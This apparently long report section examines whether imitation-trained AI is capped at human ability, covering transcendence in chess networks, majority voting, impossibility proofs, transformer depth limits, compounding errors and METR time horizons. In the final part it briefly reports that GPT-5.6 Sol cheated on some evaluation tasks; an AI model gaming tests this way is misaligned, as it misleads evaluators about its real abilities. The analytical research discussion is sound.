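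### What a predictor knows and what it writes

Suppose 70% of beginners on a forum give the same wrong answer to a puzzle, and a moderator writes "right" or "wrong" under each answer. A model has to know the solution to predict what the moderator writes. But when it continues a beginner's post, it should give that wrong answer 70% of the time. Yudkowsky compares such a model to an actress who plays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself. On this view, a predictor can know more than the people it predicts, but a perfect predictor asked to continue a human's text still writes what a human would write.

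The study by Luo and colleagues avoided this difficulty by not asking the models to write anything. It treated the abstract whose text a model predicted better as the model's choice, and the size of the difference as its confidence. Greater confidence went with greater accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues instead asked models to state their confidence, and accuracy stayed at about 20% whatever level they stated, while human experts' accuracy rose from about 5% on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. The studies used different tasks and models, so the comparison proves little, but it is what one would expect if models contain information that their written answers don't reliably express. Luo's team also found that base models did slightly better than versions trained for conversation.

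A prompt can sometimes get the model to use its knowledge. If the forum page begins with a moderator's note that the following answer is right, the model should give the solution. In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, titotal imagined a future model trained on every human chess game and no computer games. Titotal argued that it would understand chess brilliantly, but only in order to predict what someone like Magnus Carlsen would play, so Stockfish would crush it. Tom Shlomi replied that texts often give the outcome before the events, so if the training games name the winner first, telling the model that White wins may produce better play than any human's.

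Probability theory puts a number on the gain. Told that White won, a perfect predictor gives each move its usual probability multiplied by White's chance of winning after it, and then rescales so that the total is 1. Say that people in some position find a brilliant move 1% of the time and win 90% of those games, and otherwise play an ordinary move and win 45%. The brilliant move's new probability is

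0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.45) ≈ 0.02.

The model's chance of playing the move has doubled, but only from 1% to 2%. The chance of a move that people never play stays at zero. Getting much stronger play requires conditioning the model on something much less likely, such as a player who has won a thousand games in a row against grandmasters.

### Asking for more than people have written

Sutskever gave Patel an answer of this kind, saying that one could ask the model what a person "with great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do, even if no such person exists. When Patel asked where the insight would come from, Sutskever said it would come from the data of ordinary people. He argued that predicting them well means understanding the thoughts and feelings behind their behaviour, and that a model that understood those could extrapolate to someone with far greater mental ability,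 "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree". This challenges the fourth premise, since nothing in training rewards the extrapolation directly. Sutskever offered it as a plausible guess and gave no evidence.

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) treat a language model as a predictor of what a camera will show, where the "camera" is the whole process that turns the world into training text. The prompt is text that the camera is assumed to have recorded. When they gave GPT-3.5 the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the output began with regret that there was no single solution, which is a good prediction of what a document with that title would contain. When they labelled the title as a technical report from ARC, an AI safety research group, the output instead announced a full solution and described how the report would present it.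 The second output claimed more, but nobody could tell whether it was the model's best attempt.

The difficulty gets worse as the request becomes more ambitious. If nobody alive could plausibly do a task at a superhuman level, a model that predicts present-day text will predict that nobody does it, even if the model has the skill. Asking for an article from 2050 might help, but Hubinger and colleagues suspected that the models of the time wrote what a present-day author would write under a future date. They suggested training on documents in order of date, or marking each one with its date and source, so that a future date would change what the model predicts.

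An outstanding result can also change the model's prediction of who produced it. An exceptionally strong game of chess was probably played by a great human player in 1990, but almost certainly by a computer by 2022. A model asked for research beyond any human's ability will therefore tend to predict what an AI would write. This removes the human cap, although the model can imitate a stronger AI only as well as its own abilities allow. Because the imitated AI might be hostile, Hubinger and colleagues would, for safety, ask only for human work. They put the limit at what a group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in, for example, five years. Such a group could make discoveries, so even this cap would not rule out open-ended research.

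Later models still show little sign of being able to predict research advances. In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) built questions from 4,760 scientific advances reported between January 2024 and March 2026. When given four approaches, GPT-5.4 identified the successful one 79% of the time. When it had to propose an approach itself, its proposals scored only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to the real one, though a proposal that differs from the published method may still be good. It correctly predicted whether an advance would happen 49% of the time, while answering "no" to every question would have scored 57%. This last result is hard to interpret because GPT-5.4 did about equally badly on advances from before its training data ended, which suggests that the questions were testing something besides foresight.

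### What is left of the argument

The third premise is false, and the first is true only in the sense that people typed the text. Predicting a text can take more skill than writing it, and training does reward some of that extra skill, so it doesn't follow that human authorship caps the model's ability. But this doesn't show that a real model will acquire superhuman skill at research, or that it would use that skill when asked to continue a scientist's paper.

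The reinforcement learning researchers Silver and Sutton hold a more careful version of the cap. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they say that imitating people "in isolation" probably cannot reach superhuman intelligence across many important subjects, because new theorems, technologies and scientific breakthroughs lie outside what people now understand and so can't be in existing human data. They imagine an agent trained on the thoughts and expert answers of 5,000 years ago, which might have explained a physical problem by spirits. To get past such ideas, people had to make hypotheses, run experiments and change their principles when the results disagreed.

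Nardo's point applies to part of this. A model trained to predict ancient texts that recorded the tides would have been rewarded for working out the pattern, whatever the writers thought caused it. But if asked why the sea rises, the model would have answered that spirits were responsible, as an expert of the time would have written. And if two theories fit every recorded observation equally well, better prediction could not show which was true without a new experiment. Silver and Sutton's remedy is to let agents act in the world and learn from the consequences, and they believe that today's technology, with suitable algorithms, is already powerful enough for this. They therefore apply the cap only to imitation, not to current methods as a whole.

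## When an imitator outperforms the people it learned from

A model trained purely by imitation can become better than everyone it imitated. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a small network on the games of chess players rated 1000 or lower, and it played at close to 1500 without ever receiving a reward for winning. The gain came from how the team turned the network's predictions into moves, and the mathematics behind it also shows the limits of such gains.

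### The definition and what follows from it

Suppose k experts answer the same kind of question, such as what to play in a given chess position. Expert i gives answer y to question x with probability f_i(y|x). Each answer earns a reward, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns over a set of test questions. The training data contains answers from all the experts in equal shares and without their names, so the probability of answer y to question x in the data is the plain average

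f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ f_i(y|x).

A model f̂ trained on this data achieves transcendence if

R(f̂) > max_i R(f_i),

which means that it scores higher on the whole test than the best single expert does. Zhang and colleagues give the learner unlimited data and let it learn any function at all, so that any limit they find comes from imitation and not from a particular network.

Under these assumptions, an exact imitator never achieves transcendence. The training loss is lowest when f̂ equals f̄, and the reward of a mixture is the average of the rewards of its parts, so

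R(f̂) = (1/k) Σ R(f_i) ≤ max_i R(f_i).

If three experts score 50%, 60% and 70%, the imitator scores 60%.

But a user can adjust the model's predictions before sampling from them. Language models have a temperature setting τ, which usually raises every probability to the power 1/τ and then rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 1 nothing changes. As τ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely answer approaches 1, so the model gives the answer that the experts as a group gave most often. Zhang's team calls this a majority vote, although the winning answer only needs more votes than any other. They prove that the model beats the best expert at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if always giving the winning answer would beat that expert, because the model's reward approaches the reward for the winning answers as the temperature falls.

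One noisy expert is enough for this to work. Say an expert picks at random among 10 legal moves 40% of the time and otherwise plays the single best move. The random picks are right one time in ten, so the expert plays the best move

0.6 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 64% of the time,

and each of the nine other moves 4% of the time. An exact imitator is also right 64% of the time. Setting τ = 0.5 squares each probability before rescaling, which gives the best move 0.4096 / (0.4096 + 9 × 0.0016), or about 97%. A model that always takes the most likely move is right every time. It has learned nothing that the expert didn't know, but it no longer makes the random slips.

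The vote can succeed even when hardly anyone knows the answer. If ten experts each know a different tenth of the subject and guess at random among 10 answers on the rest, each is right 19% of the time. On any question, one expert knows the answer and the other nine spread their guesses evenly across all 10 answers, so the right answer gets 19% of the total probability and each wrong answer gets 9%. Choosing the most probable answer is therefore right every time.

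### Mistakes that people share

Suppose that in some position seven out of ten experts always play the same mistake and the other three always play the best move. An exact imitator plays the best move 30% of the time. At τ = 0.5 that falls to about 16%, and it approaches 0 as τ does. More data from the same experts only reinforces the mistake, because most of them make it.

Real players do share mistakes. Maia is a set of nine networks, each trained to predict the moves of Lichess players in a narrow rating band. In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues show a position where the networks predict that people keep playing a tempting but wrong pawn move until they are rated about 1500. A vote among weaker players could well choose that move.

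Low temperature can still improve play on average. If a game mixes positions like the 64% example with positions like the shared mistake, always taking the top move beats sampling as long as the shared mistakes make up less than about 55% of positions. But the model will then make those mistakes every time, which an opponent could learn to exploit.

How much error survives a vote depends on how far the voters go wrong together. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models yes-or-no decisions in which one hidden factor affects every voter. If each voter is right with probability p, and ρ measures how strongly the hidden factor ties their errors together, an infinitely large majority is wrong with probability

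Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.5, that comes to 12%, compared with 20% for a single voter. For pairs of AI models from different families, the measured correlations mostly leave between 21% and 90% of the single voter's error, so even an infinite majority would be wrong between 4% and 18% of the time.

A majority vote can also do worse than the best voter. In a test of 15 language models, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The majority vote scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but vote counts weren't enough to identify which one. Human experts may share fewer errors than these models did, but their majority vote would also be wrong whenever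 most of them chose the same wrong answer.

### The chess experiment

Zhang's team tested the theory with networks of 50 million parameters, using public game records from Lichess. One network was trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The training data contained the text of the moves and the result, but no ratings, picture of the board or rules. Each network then played 300 games against Stockfish set to three strengths, and it lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

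At a temperature of 0.001, the first two networks played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their training data. The third did not outperform the best players it had learned from.

Much of the gain came from a few positions. By Stockfish's estimate, low temperature raised the first network's chances of winning by only about 2 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to 40.0%, but by more than 5 points in some positions. This fits how weak players often lose. They play reasonably until they make one serious blunder, and the vote removes these blunders if different players make different ones.

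Zhang and colleagues attribute the third network's failure to a lack of diversity. They suggest that a player rated 1000 plays like a noisy 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not play like a noisy 2000. To test the diversity explanation, they took positions that occurred more than 100 times in the data and measured how much players' moves varied. Moves varied most in the games capped at 1000 and least in those capped at 1500. A simulation also supported the explanation. Five artificial experts labelled data with noisy copies of the correct rule, and a model trained on their labels beat the best of them when the experts differed a lot and the temperature was low.

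The explanation is plausible, but the chess evidence for it comes from three datasets. Most of it covers openings and endgames, because positions from the middle of a game rarely recur. None of the three networks got clearly past 1500, but this may also be because a network of this size, playing from move text alone, can't get much further whoever it learns from.

### Why stronger players are harder to outdo

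Maia shows a similar pattern over a wider range of ratings. Anderson and colleagues reported that each network played above the level of the people it had learned from. They likened playing the weakest one, Maia 1100, to playing a committee of 1100-rated players. Maia 1100's Lichess page has shown a rating of 1520 in bullet, the fastest form of chess.

The advantage disappeared when the networks imitated stronger players. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) observed in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* that the networks gained much less strength from one rating band to the next than the players did. The strongest network, trained on games by players rated 1900 to 1999, seemed clearly weaker than those players except in bullet chess, where players have little time to plan. In Go, networks that imitated top experts and masters had reached at most the middle of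 the expert range.

Lack of variety may not account for this. The networks correctly predicted 53.2% of moves by players rated 1900 and 51.1% of moves by players rated 1100, so the stronger players were only slightly more predictable, though some of the misses were surely the networks' own errors. Jacob's team suspected that stronger players plan more deeply. When they let the networks look ahead with a short search, accuracy rose by 0.2 percentage points for the weaker players and by 1.1 for the stronger ones. In Zhang's theory, the learner copies its experts perfectly before the vote. A real network may fail to learn their planning, and lowering the temperature can't make up for that.

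A more recent imitator also gained little from training on stronger players' games. *CHSM8* (Badanin, 2026) trained a network of 210 million parameters on about a billion games between players rated at least 1800. Always playing its top move, the network reached 1837 on a scale set by Stockfish. Further training on games between players rated at least 2200 added only 53 points, bringing it to 1890. The scale doesn't match Lichess ratings, so these figures can't show whether the network outperformed the players it learned from.

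Search can make up much of the difference. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a program that learned only from human games, including who won them. Allie looks ahead using its predictions of who will win, and it searches longer in positions where a person would think longer. With this search, it played about as well as opponents rated 2500, which is grandmaster level. The result shows that a network can learn enough from people to play far better than its first guess at a move, though it isn't transcendence, because the training data included strong players.

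### Three ways of pooling what people know

Voting is only one way to outdo every individual in a group. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) distinguish three in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*: skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalisation. To test these, they built a fictional world with 54,500 facts linking about 25,000 people, places and other entities, and had simulated experts, who each knew some of the facts, write short paragraphs about it. They trained language models on these paragraphs, then had the models complete sentences stating facts from the world. Because the names were invented, the models couldn't have seen the answers in pretraining.

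Denoising, the vote described above, requires experts who make independent errors. With 100 experts who each had only 20% of the facts right, the model completed more than 80% of the sentences correctly at temperature 0, but at temperature 1 its accuracy stayed close to the experts'.

Selection means following whoever is likely to know. It works even when people outside a field share the same misconceptions, provided that they mostly leave the writing to those inside it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer are each right 90% of the time in their own field and 30% of the time in the other's, which averages 60% over both. If each writes 90% of the text on their own field, an exact imitator is right

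0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 84% of the time.

This beats both experts without lowering the temperature. It doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that every expert answers every question equally often. If the two wrote equally about both fields, the imitator would fall back to 60%, and if each wrote mostly about the other's field, it would drop to 36%. Abreu's team proves that for two experts a and b, transcendence of this kind requires

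E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0,

where r is an expert's reward on a question, g is the chance that this expert wrote the answer in the data, and E is the average over test questions. In other words, the expert who writes more on a question must tend to be the better one. In the experiment, accuracy came close to 100% with enough experts, even when each knew only 1% of the facts, and it rose as they kept more closely to what they knew.

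The economist Tom Cunningham made the same point two years earlier in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans* (2023). He argues that language models work so well only because people tend to write about what they know, and notes that such a model will also answer astrology questions like an astrologer. In his account, this selection can let a model beat the best person overall, but not the best person on each question, because on any one question the model is copying someone who already knows the answer.

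Generalisation can achieve the second. Say a machine with two switches produces 10 units an hour. One engineer knows that flipping the first switch cuts this by 4, and another knows that flipping the second cuts it by 6. A model trained on both engineers' notes can work out that flipping both switches stops the machine, which neither engineer could have known alone. This assumes that the effects add up. If the switches interact, the answer is wrong, and nothing in either engineer's notes would reveal the error.

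Abreu's team tested this with questions that join two facts, such as which award a film's screenwriter received. No expert knew both facts. After training on 80,000 joined facts that individual experts did know, the model got 34% right, compared with 20% for guessing the most common answer of the right type. More varied wording in the paragraphs raised this to 37%. Writing out the intermediate step, in this example the screenwriter's name, raised it to over 60%. That step turns the problem into selection, because each fact has an expert who knows it.

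Abreu's team argues that a learner biased toward simple solutions will start combining facts once memorising the joined facts takes more storage than memorising the single facts plus a rule for joining them. With 80,000 joined facts and about 54,500 single ones, that condition was probably met, yet the model still failed most questions when it had to answer directly. It knew the single facts almost perfectly, so its difficulty was in combining them.

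### Skill discovery

Abreu and colleagues say their framework does not capture "skill discovery", an omission that matters most for open-ended research. In all three of their experiments, someone already knew the answer or each of its parts, and the training data also showed how to join the parts. The chess result is limited in the same way. Zhang and colleagues write that removing errors is not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond those of human experts, or that low temperature leads to new abstract reasoning.

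Low temperature may even make discovery less likely. In the previous section's example, people found a brilliant move 1% of the time. An exact imitator would also play it 1% of the time, but a model that always takes the most common move would never play it. New scientific ideas usually start as minority views, so a vote among scientists at that point would reject them. Repeated sampling at a temperature of 1 would eventually produce the brilliant move, but identifying it would require something other than a vote.

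Combining known facts can still produce discoveries, and imitation might go further, as with the tide records in the previous section. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that picks up a cycle no astronomer had noticed, because it starts with different assumptions about which patterns are likely. Someone could then find the cycle by studying the model's predictions of new observations. In 2023, Cunningham knew of no clear case where a language model had outperformed people in this way.

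## Mathematical arguments that a ceiling exists

An imitator can outdo the people it copies, so the fact that people wrote the training data isn't enough to prove that current methods have a ceiling. Sceptics have instead based proofs on how hard it is to learn human behaviour, on the fixed number of layers in a network, and on how small errors add up over a long task. Most of the dispute is about whether the proofs' assumptions hold for real systems.

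### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, argue that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable, which means that no method can do it in an amount of time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem. Their proof concerns an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has every advantage. Ingenia can draw perfect samples from a distribution D of situations and the behaviours people show in them, and may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, that satisfies

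Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

Here s is a situation, n is the length of its description, B is the set of all possible behaviours, and B_s contains the ones a person might show in s. The fraction is the success rate of a random choice. For example, if people might give 2 of 8 possible replies, a random choice succeeds 25% of the time, and Ingenia's program only has to do slightly better. The margin ε(n) may shrink as situations get longer, as long as it shrinks no faster than an inverse power of n.

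The proof relies on a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives samples (x, y), where y is a single bit, and a promise that one of two things is true: either some short, fast program predicts y from x perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The solver has to say which. In 2022 Shuichi Hirahara proved this puzzle intractable, given standard assumptions in complexity theory. Now suppose that Ingenia had a fast learning method. Anyone could then solve the puzzle quickly:

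1. Give the method samples from the puzzle, as if x were a situation and y a person's behaviour.
2. Test the resulting program on fresh samples.
3. Repeat this enough times and keep the best program.
4. Answer "perfect" if that program beats chance and "chance" if it doesn't.

Since the puzzle has no fast solution, Ingenia can't have a fast learning method. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that looks human only until someone tests it properly.

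Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds the mistake in step 1. Ingenia's method only had to work on human behaviour, but the puzzle's samples can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. A method might learn the first kind of data and fail on the second. The proof uses the letter D for both, which makes the difference easy to miss.

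Guerzhoy argues that something in the proof must be wrong by replacing "human behaviour" with "labels of photographs". The rest of the proof stays the same, so it would also show that computers cannot learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection on which neural networks succeeded in 2012. It would even show that computers cannot learn to tell whether a picture is brighter or darker than average grey.

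The theorem does establish that no fast method can learn every distribution. For example, if y is one bit of a cryptographic hash made with a secret key, a short program containing the key predicts y perfectly, but to anyone without the key the samples look like coin tosses. Human behaviour, by contrast, mostly has structure that a learning method can exploit if it favours the right kind. Chess players follow the rules of chess, and photographs contain edges and objects, which networks designed for images exploit.

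One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm with pen and paper, so human data does include the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that the data would then usually include the written steps too, which makes learning easier, and that people mostly run algorithms for which published code exists. He argues only that nobody has shown human behaviour to be unlearnable, and doesn't claim to have shown that it is learnable.

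Van Rooij and colleagues set a low bar for success to make their theorem strong, but this also creates a problem. If the theorem applied to human behaviour, no practical method could predict complex behaviour even slightly better than chance. Yet GPT-3 guesses the next token correctly 56% of the time, which is far above chance for a vocabulary of about 50,000. This doesn't refute the theorem, because van Rooij and colleagues allow for success in "trivially simple situations", and a result about ever-longer situations can't be refuted at any one length. For the same reason, the theorem can't be used to work out the length at which a real system must fail.

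Even if the theorem were sound, it would not show that machines can't do open-ended research. The theorem is about human-like behaviour, and a system could make discoveries while behaving quite unlike a person.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a different impossibility argument in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They hold that people, and the environments people act in, are complex systems that we cannot model accurately. They reject two replies. One cites the theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate practically any function, and the principle that a computer can simulate any physical process. The other cites rising benchmark scores, which they think reflect contaminated training data and badly built tests. They are right that the approximation theorem gives optimists little support, since it shows only that a suitable network exists, not that training will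 find it. But their conclusion follows only if a machine must model such systems accurately to act well among them. Human scientists work in the same unpredictable world without an accurate model of it, so Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why machines would require one when people do not.

### What one forward pass can compute

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, 2023) shows that a transformer's forward pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class solvable by circuits of threshold gates with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate switches on when enough of its inputs are on. The result assumes that the precision of the network's internal numbers grows only as the logarithm of the input length. Each transformer layer then only adds, multiplies, divides and compares fairly short numbers, which a threshold circuit can do in a fixed number of steps. Since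 the transformer has a fixed number of layers, a threshold circuit can also compute the whole forward pass in a fixed number of steps.

TC⁰ includes multiplication and sorting. Researchers believe, but haven't proved, that it leaves out many problems in which each step depends on the last. For example, suppose a ball is under one of five cups in a row, and someone reads out a list of swaps. A person can follow the ball from swap to swap, but a network that must answer in one forward pass can't do this with a long list, because there are more swaps than layers.

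The network could take a shortcut, however, by combining neighbouring swaps into pairs, all at the same time, then combining the pairs into fours, and so on. A list of 1,024 swaps takes 10 rounds of this, and a list of a million takes 20. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a depth growing logarithmically in this way is enough for every problem that involves keeping track of a fixed number of states, as the cups do, and for telling whether a chain of links connects two points. A model with a fixed number of layers must still fail at some length if the usual conjectures are true, but adding a few layers doubles that length. The limit may therefore be far beyond any list that people would actually give it.

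Some problems have no known shortcut. If the task is to hash a text, hash the result, and repeat this a thousand times, nobody knows how to skip ahead. Here a chain of thought makes a real difference. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a model gains from writing more:

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | What a suitable model can compute |
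|---|---|
| None | Nothing outside TC⁰ |
| About log n | Only slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Every problem like the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a small change to how the network rescales its internal numbers. The problems in the last row include almost everything people use computers for, so a model allowed to write enough text has no limits of this kind beyond those of an ordinary computer.

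We can infer much less about practical ability from these theorems. They show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. A model that can express a computation may also need far too many tokens to carry it out. Some sceptics suspect that limited serial depth also stops a model from learning new concepts. The theorems don't settle this because they concern only what a finished network can compute.

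We can at least measure how well a model does without a chain of thought. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which it is expected to succeed half the time. The post *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* roughly estimates this horizon at 15 to 40 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra when it has to answer immediately, compared with 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5.

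The estimate is shaky. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which left too few hard tasks to fit a curve. The post therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. Without these, the estimate from the short-answer tasks was 2.5 hours. For the 16 benchmarks that could be used to make estimates individually, the median estimate was only 2 or 3 minutes.

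Astra followed chains of up to ten lookups without a mistake, while GPT-5.5 had scored 63%. Astra still solved only 31% of sudoku puzzles and 15% of KenKen puzzles, which people solve by a long series of deductions. Adding 500 tokens of plain counting to the prompt raised its score on competition mathematics from 77% to 89%. Counting tokens let the network do more computation in parallel, but they can't carry a result back to the first layer, so some of the errors that seemed to come from too little depth came from too little parallel computation. A single forward pass does have limits, but they have changed greatly from one model to the next, and a model in normal use can write out its reasoning.

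### Errors that add up

Writing more tokens gives a model more steps, and also more chances to go wrong. LeCun has argued for years that this dooms systems that produce text one token at a time. Let e be the chance that any given token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the chances are independent and there is no way back, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n.

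By the same arithmetic, a system with a 0.1% error rate per step has a 50% chance of finishing 693 steps, about a 37% chance of finishing 1,000 (0.999^1000), and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of finishing 10,000. In LeCun's view, a lower error rate only postpones the failure.

The assumption that there's no way back does most of the work. A model can write "that can't be right" and start again, and a programming agent finds out about many of its mistakes when a test fails. Suppose that the model still makes a mistake at 0.1% of steps, but after a mistake has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and repairing it. In the long run the share of time it spends in error is

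0.001 / (0.001 + 0.1) ≈ 1%.

The work is in good order 99% of the time, whether the model has taken a thousand steps or a million. LeCun's formula still applies to mistakes that can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of the data. The length of a task therefore matters less than whether the model can recover from its mistakes.

There is a reason to think that pure imitation is bad at recovering. A driver who stays in the middle of the lane leaves no record of how to get back from the edge of the road. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell analysed this problem in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010). Their learner copies an expert's recorded actions, which is behaviour cloning, and errs with probability e in the situations that the expert got into. The task has T steps, and each step costs at most 1. At every step there is a chance of at most e that the learner makes its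 first mistake, after which it may be lost for the rest of the task, at a cost of up to T. Over T steps, the extra cost compared with the expert is therefore at most

T × e × T = eT².

With e = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound is 100. That is the highest cost possible in 100 steps, so the bound guarantees nothing. Even if one mistake ruins every later step, the average cost is about 37.

In a method that Ross and Bagnell published with Geoffrey Gordon in 2011, the learner acts for itself, the expert marks what it should have done in the situations it reached, and the learner also trains on these corrections. The bound then falls to eT, or 1 in the same example, provided that a single mistake adds no more than a fixed amount to the total loss when the expert takes over afterwards. Reinforcement learning similarly trains language models on their own attempts, including their mistakes. The score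 given to an attempt is less informative than an expert's correction, but it applies to situations that the model itself reached.

Behaviour cloning may not even need the corrections. Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra reached this conclusion in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024). Ross and Bagnell had treated e as given, whereas Foster and his co-authors asked how small the error becomes when the learner trains on n complete demonstrations with the logarithmic loss, which is also the loss used in pretraining. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, the extra cost is at most a constant times

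R log N / n,

where N is the number of strategies the learner chooses among and R is the largest total reward that a task can give. The number of steps doesn't appear. If the reward is just pass or fail at the end, then R is 1 and a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a short one. If each step can earn up to 1, then R equals T and the cost grows linearly.

This is consistent with the older bound, because a longer demonstration also contains more examples. If the same strategy applies at every step, the error per step tends to fall in proportion to 1/(nT), so eT² becomes T/n. Foster and his co-authors showed that, without further assumptions, live access to the expert cannot improve on cloning of this kind.

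This result holds only if the expert's strategy is among those the learner can represent, and if that set of strategies does not become more complex as tasks get longer. An expert who acts partly at random is harder to copy, and the error then shrinks more slowly as demonstrations are added. The first condition may have failed for the chess networks that seemed unable to learn strong players' planning, and it could also fail for a language model that imitates a scientist.

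### Copying someone who knows more

The first condition also fails when the expert acts on information that the imitator can't see. Pedro Ortega, Markus Kunesch and colleagues analysed this case in *Shaking the Foundations* (2021). Suppose that a patient needs one of two drugs. Doctors have seen a laboratory test and give the right drug 90% of the time, deciding afresh each day, but the test result isn't in the records. A model trained on those records starts with a random choice, say drug A. In the records, doctors who gave A were right 90% of the time, so the model now predicts as if A had a 90% chance of being right. The next day it picks A again with probability

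0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%,

and if it does, its implied confidence rises to almost 99%. The patient's condition hasn't given any sign yet. The model has treated its own guess as evidence, which Ortega and colleagues call a delusion.

More records don't help, since the model already predicts them as well as anyone could without the test. The model's mistake is treating its own actions as if an informed doctor had chosen them. An agent that treated its own choices as interventions, which carry no information about the hidden cause, would stay at 50% until the patient got better or worse. Ortega and colleagues show that a model can learn to treat its actions this way if its training includes corrections to them as well as recordings of the expert's actions.

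One of Yudkowsky's examples of such hidden information is the results section of a scientific paper. The paper's author read the measurements off an instrument, but a model continuing the text has to guess them and may then reason from its guesses as if they were data. This is a real limit on imitating text, but a weaker one on current methods as a whole, because an agent with tools can run the measurement and read the result, and a model can learn from scored practice to say that it doesn't know.

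### How long a task models can finish

If errors accumulated as LeCun's formula suggests, models would struggle most with long tasks. METR's time horizons are the best-known evidence on this. METR fits a curve that relates a model's success rate on a task to how long the task took human experts. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

The horizons have grown fast. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives about 5 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra, who now works at METR, had guessed in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. By March she thought that guess was much too low. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), uses a new set of tasks, some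 of them far longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

In LeCun's formula, a 50% horizon of 5 hours corresponds to an error rate of about 13% per hour of human work, and a horizon of 40 hours to less than 2%. So either the formula is wrong or the error rate has fallen about as fast as the tasks have grown. Either way, the formula doesn't give a task length at which progress has to stop.

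Other details also count against a constant error rate. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at around a third, always failed at around a third and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. If each run at this length were a coin toss, all six would agree on only about 3% of tasks. Most of GPT-5's failures therefore came from something it couldn't do in the particular task, rather than from occasional slips that could happen in any long task.

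*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 30-minute tasks were barely harder for models than 2-minute tasks. If models made errors at a constant rate per minute, a model that succeeded at 95% of 2-minute tasks would succeed at only 46% of 30-minute ones. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length, so progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours is a much larger advance than progress from 3 minutes to 30.

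The horizon estimates are uncertain, especially the long ones. METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable for the task suite in use until the autumn. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks took people that long. Cotra's 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, and its horizon was 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those runs and more than 270 hours if it counted cheating as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

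The horizon estimates also depend on the choice of curve. METR (2026) calculated that reasonable alternatives would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The trend is more robust than the individual estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling time by no more than 10%, although a systematic error in those times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

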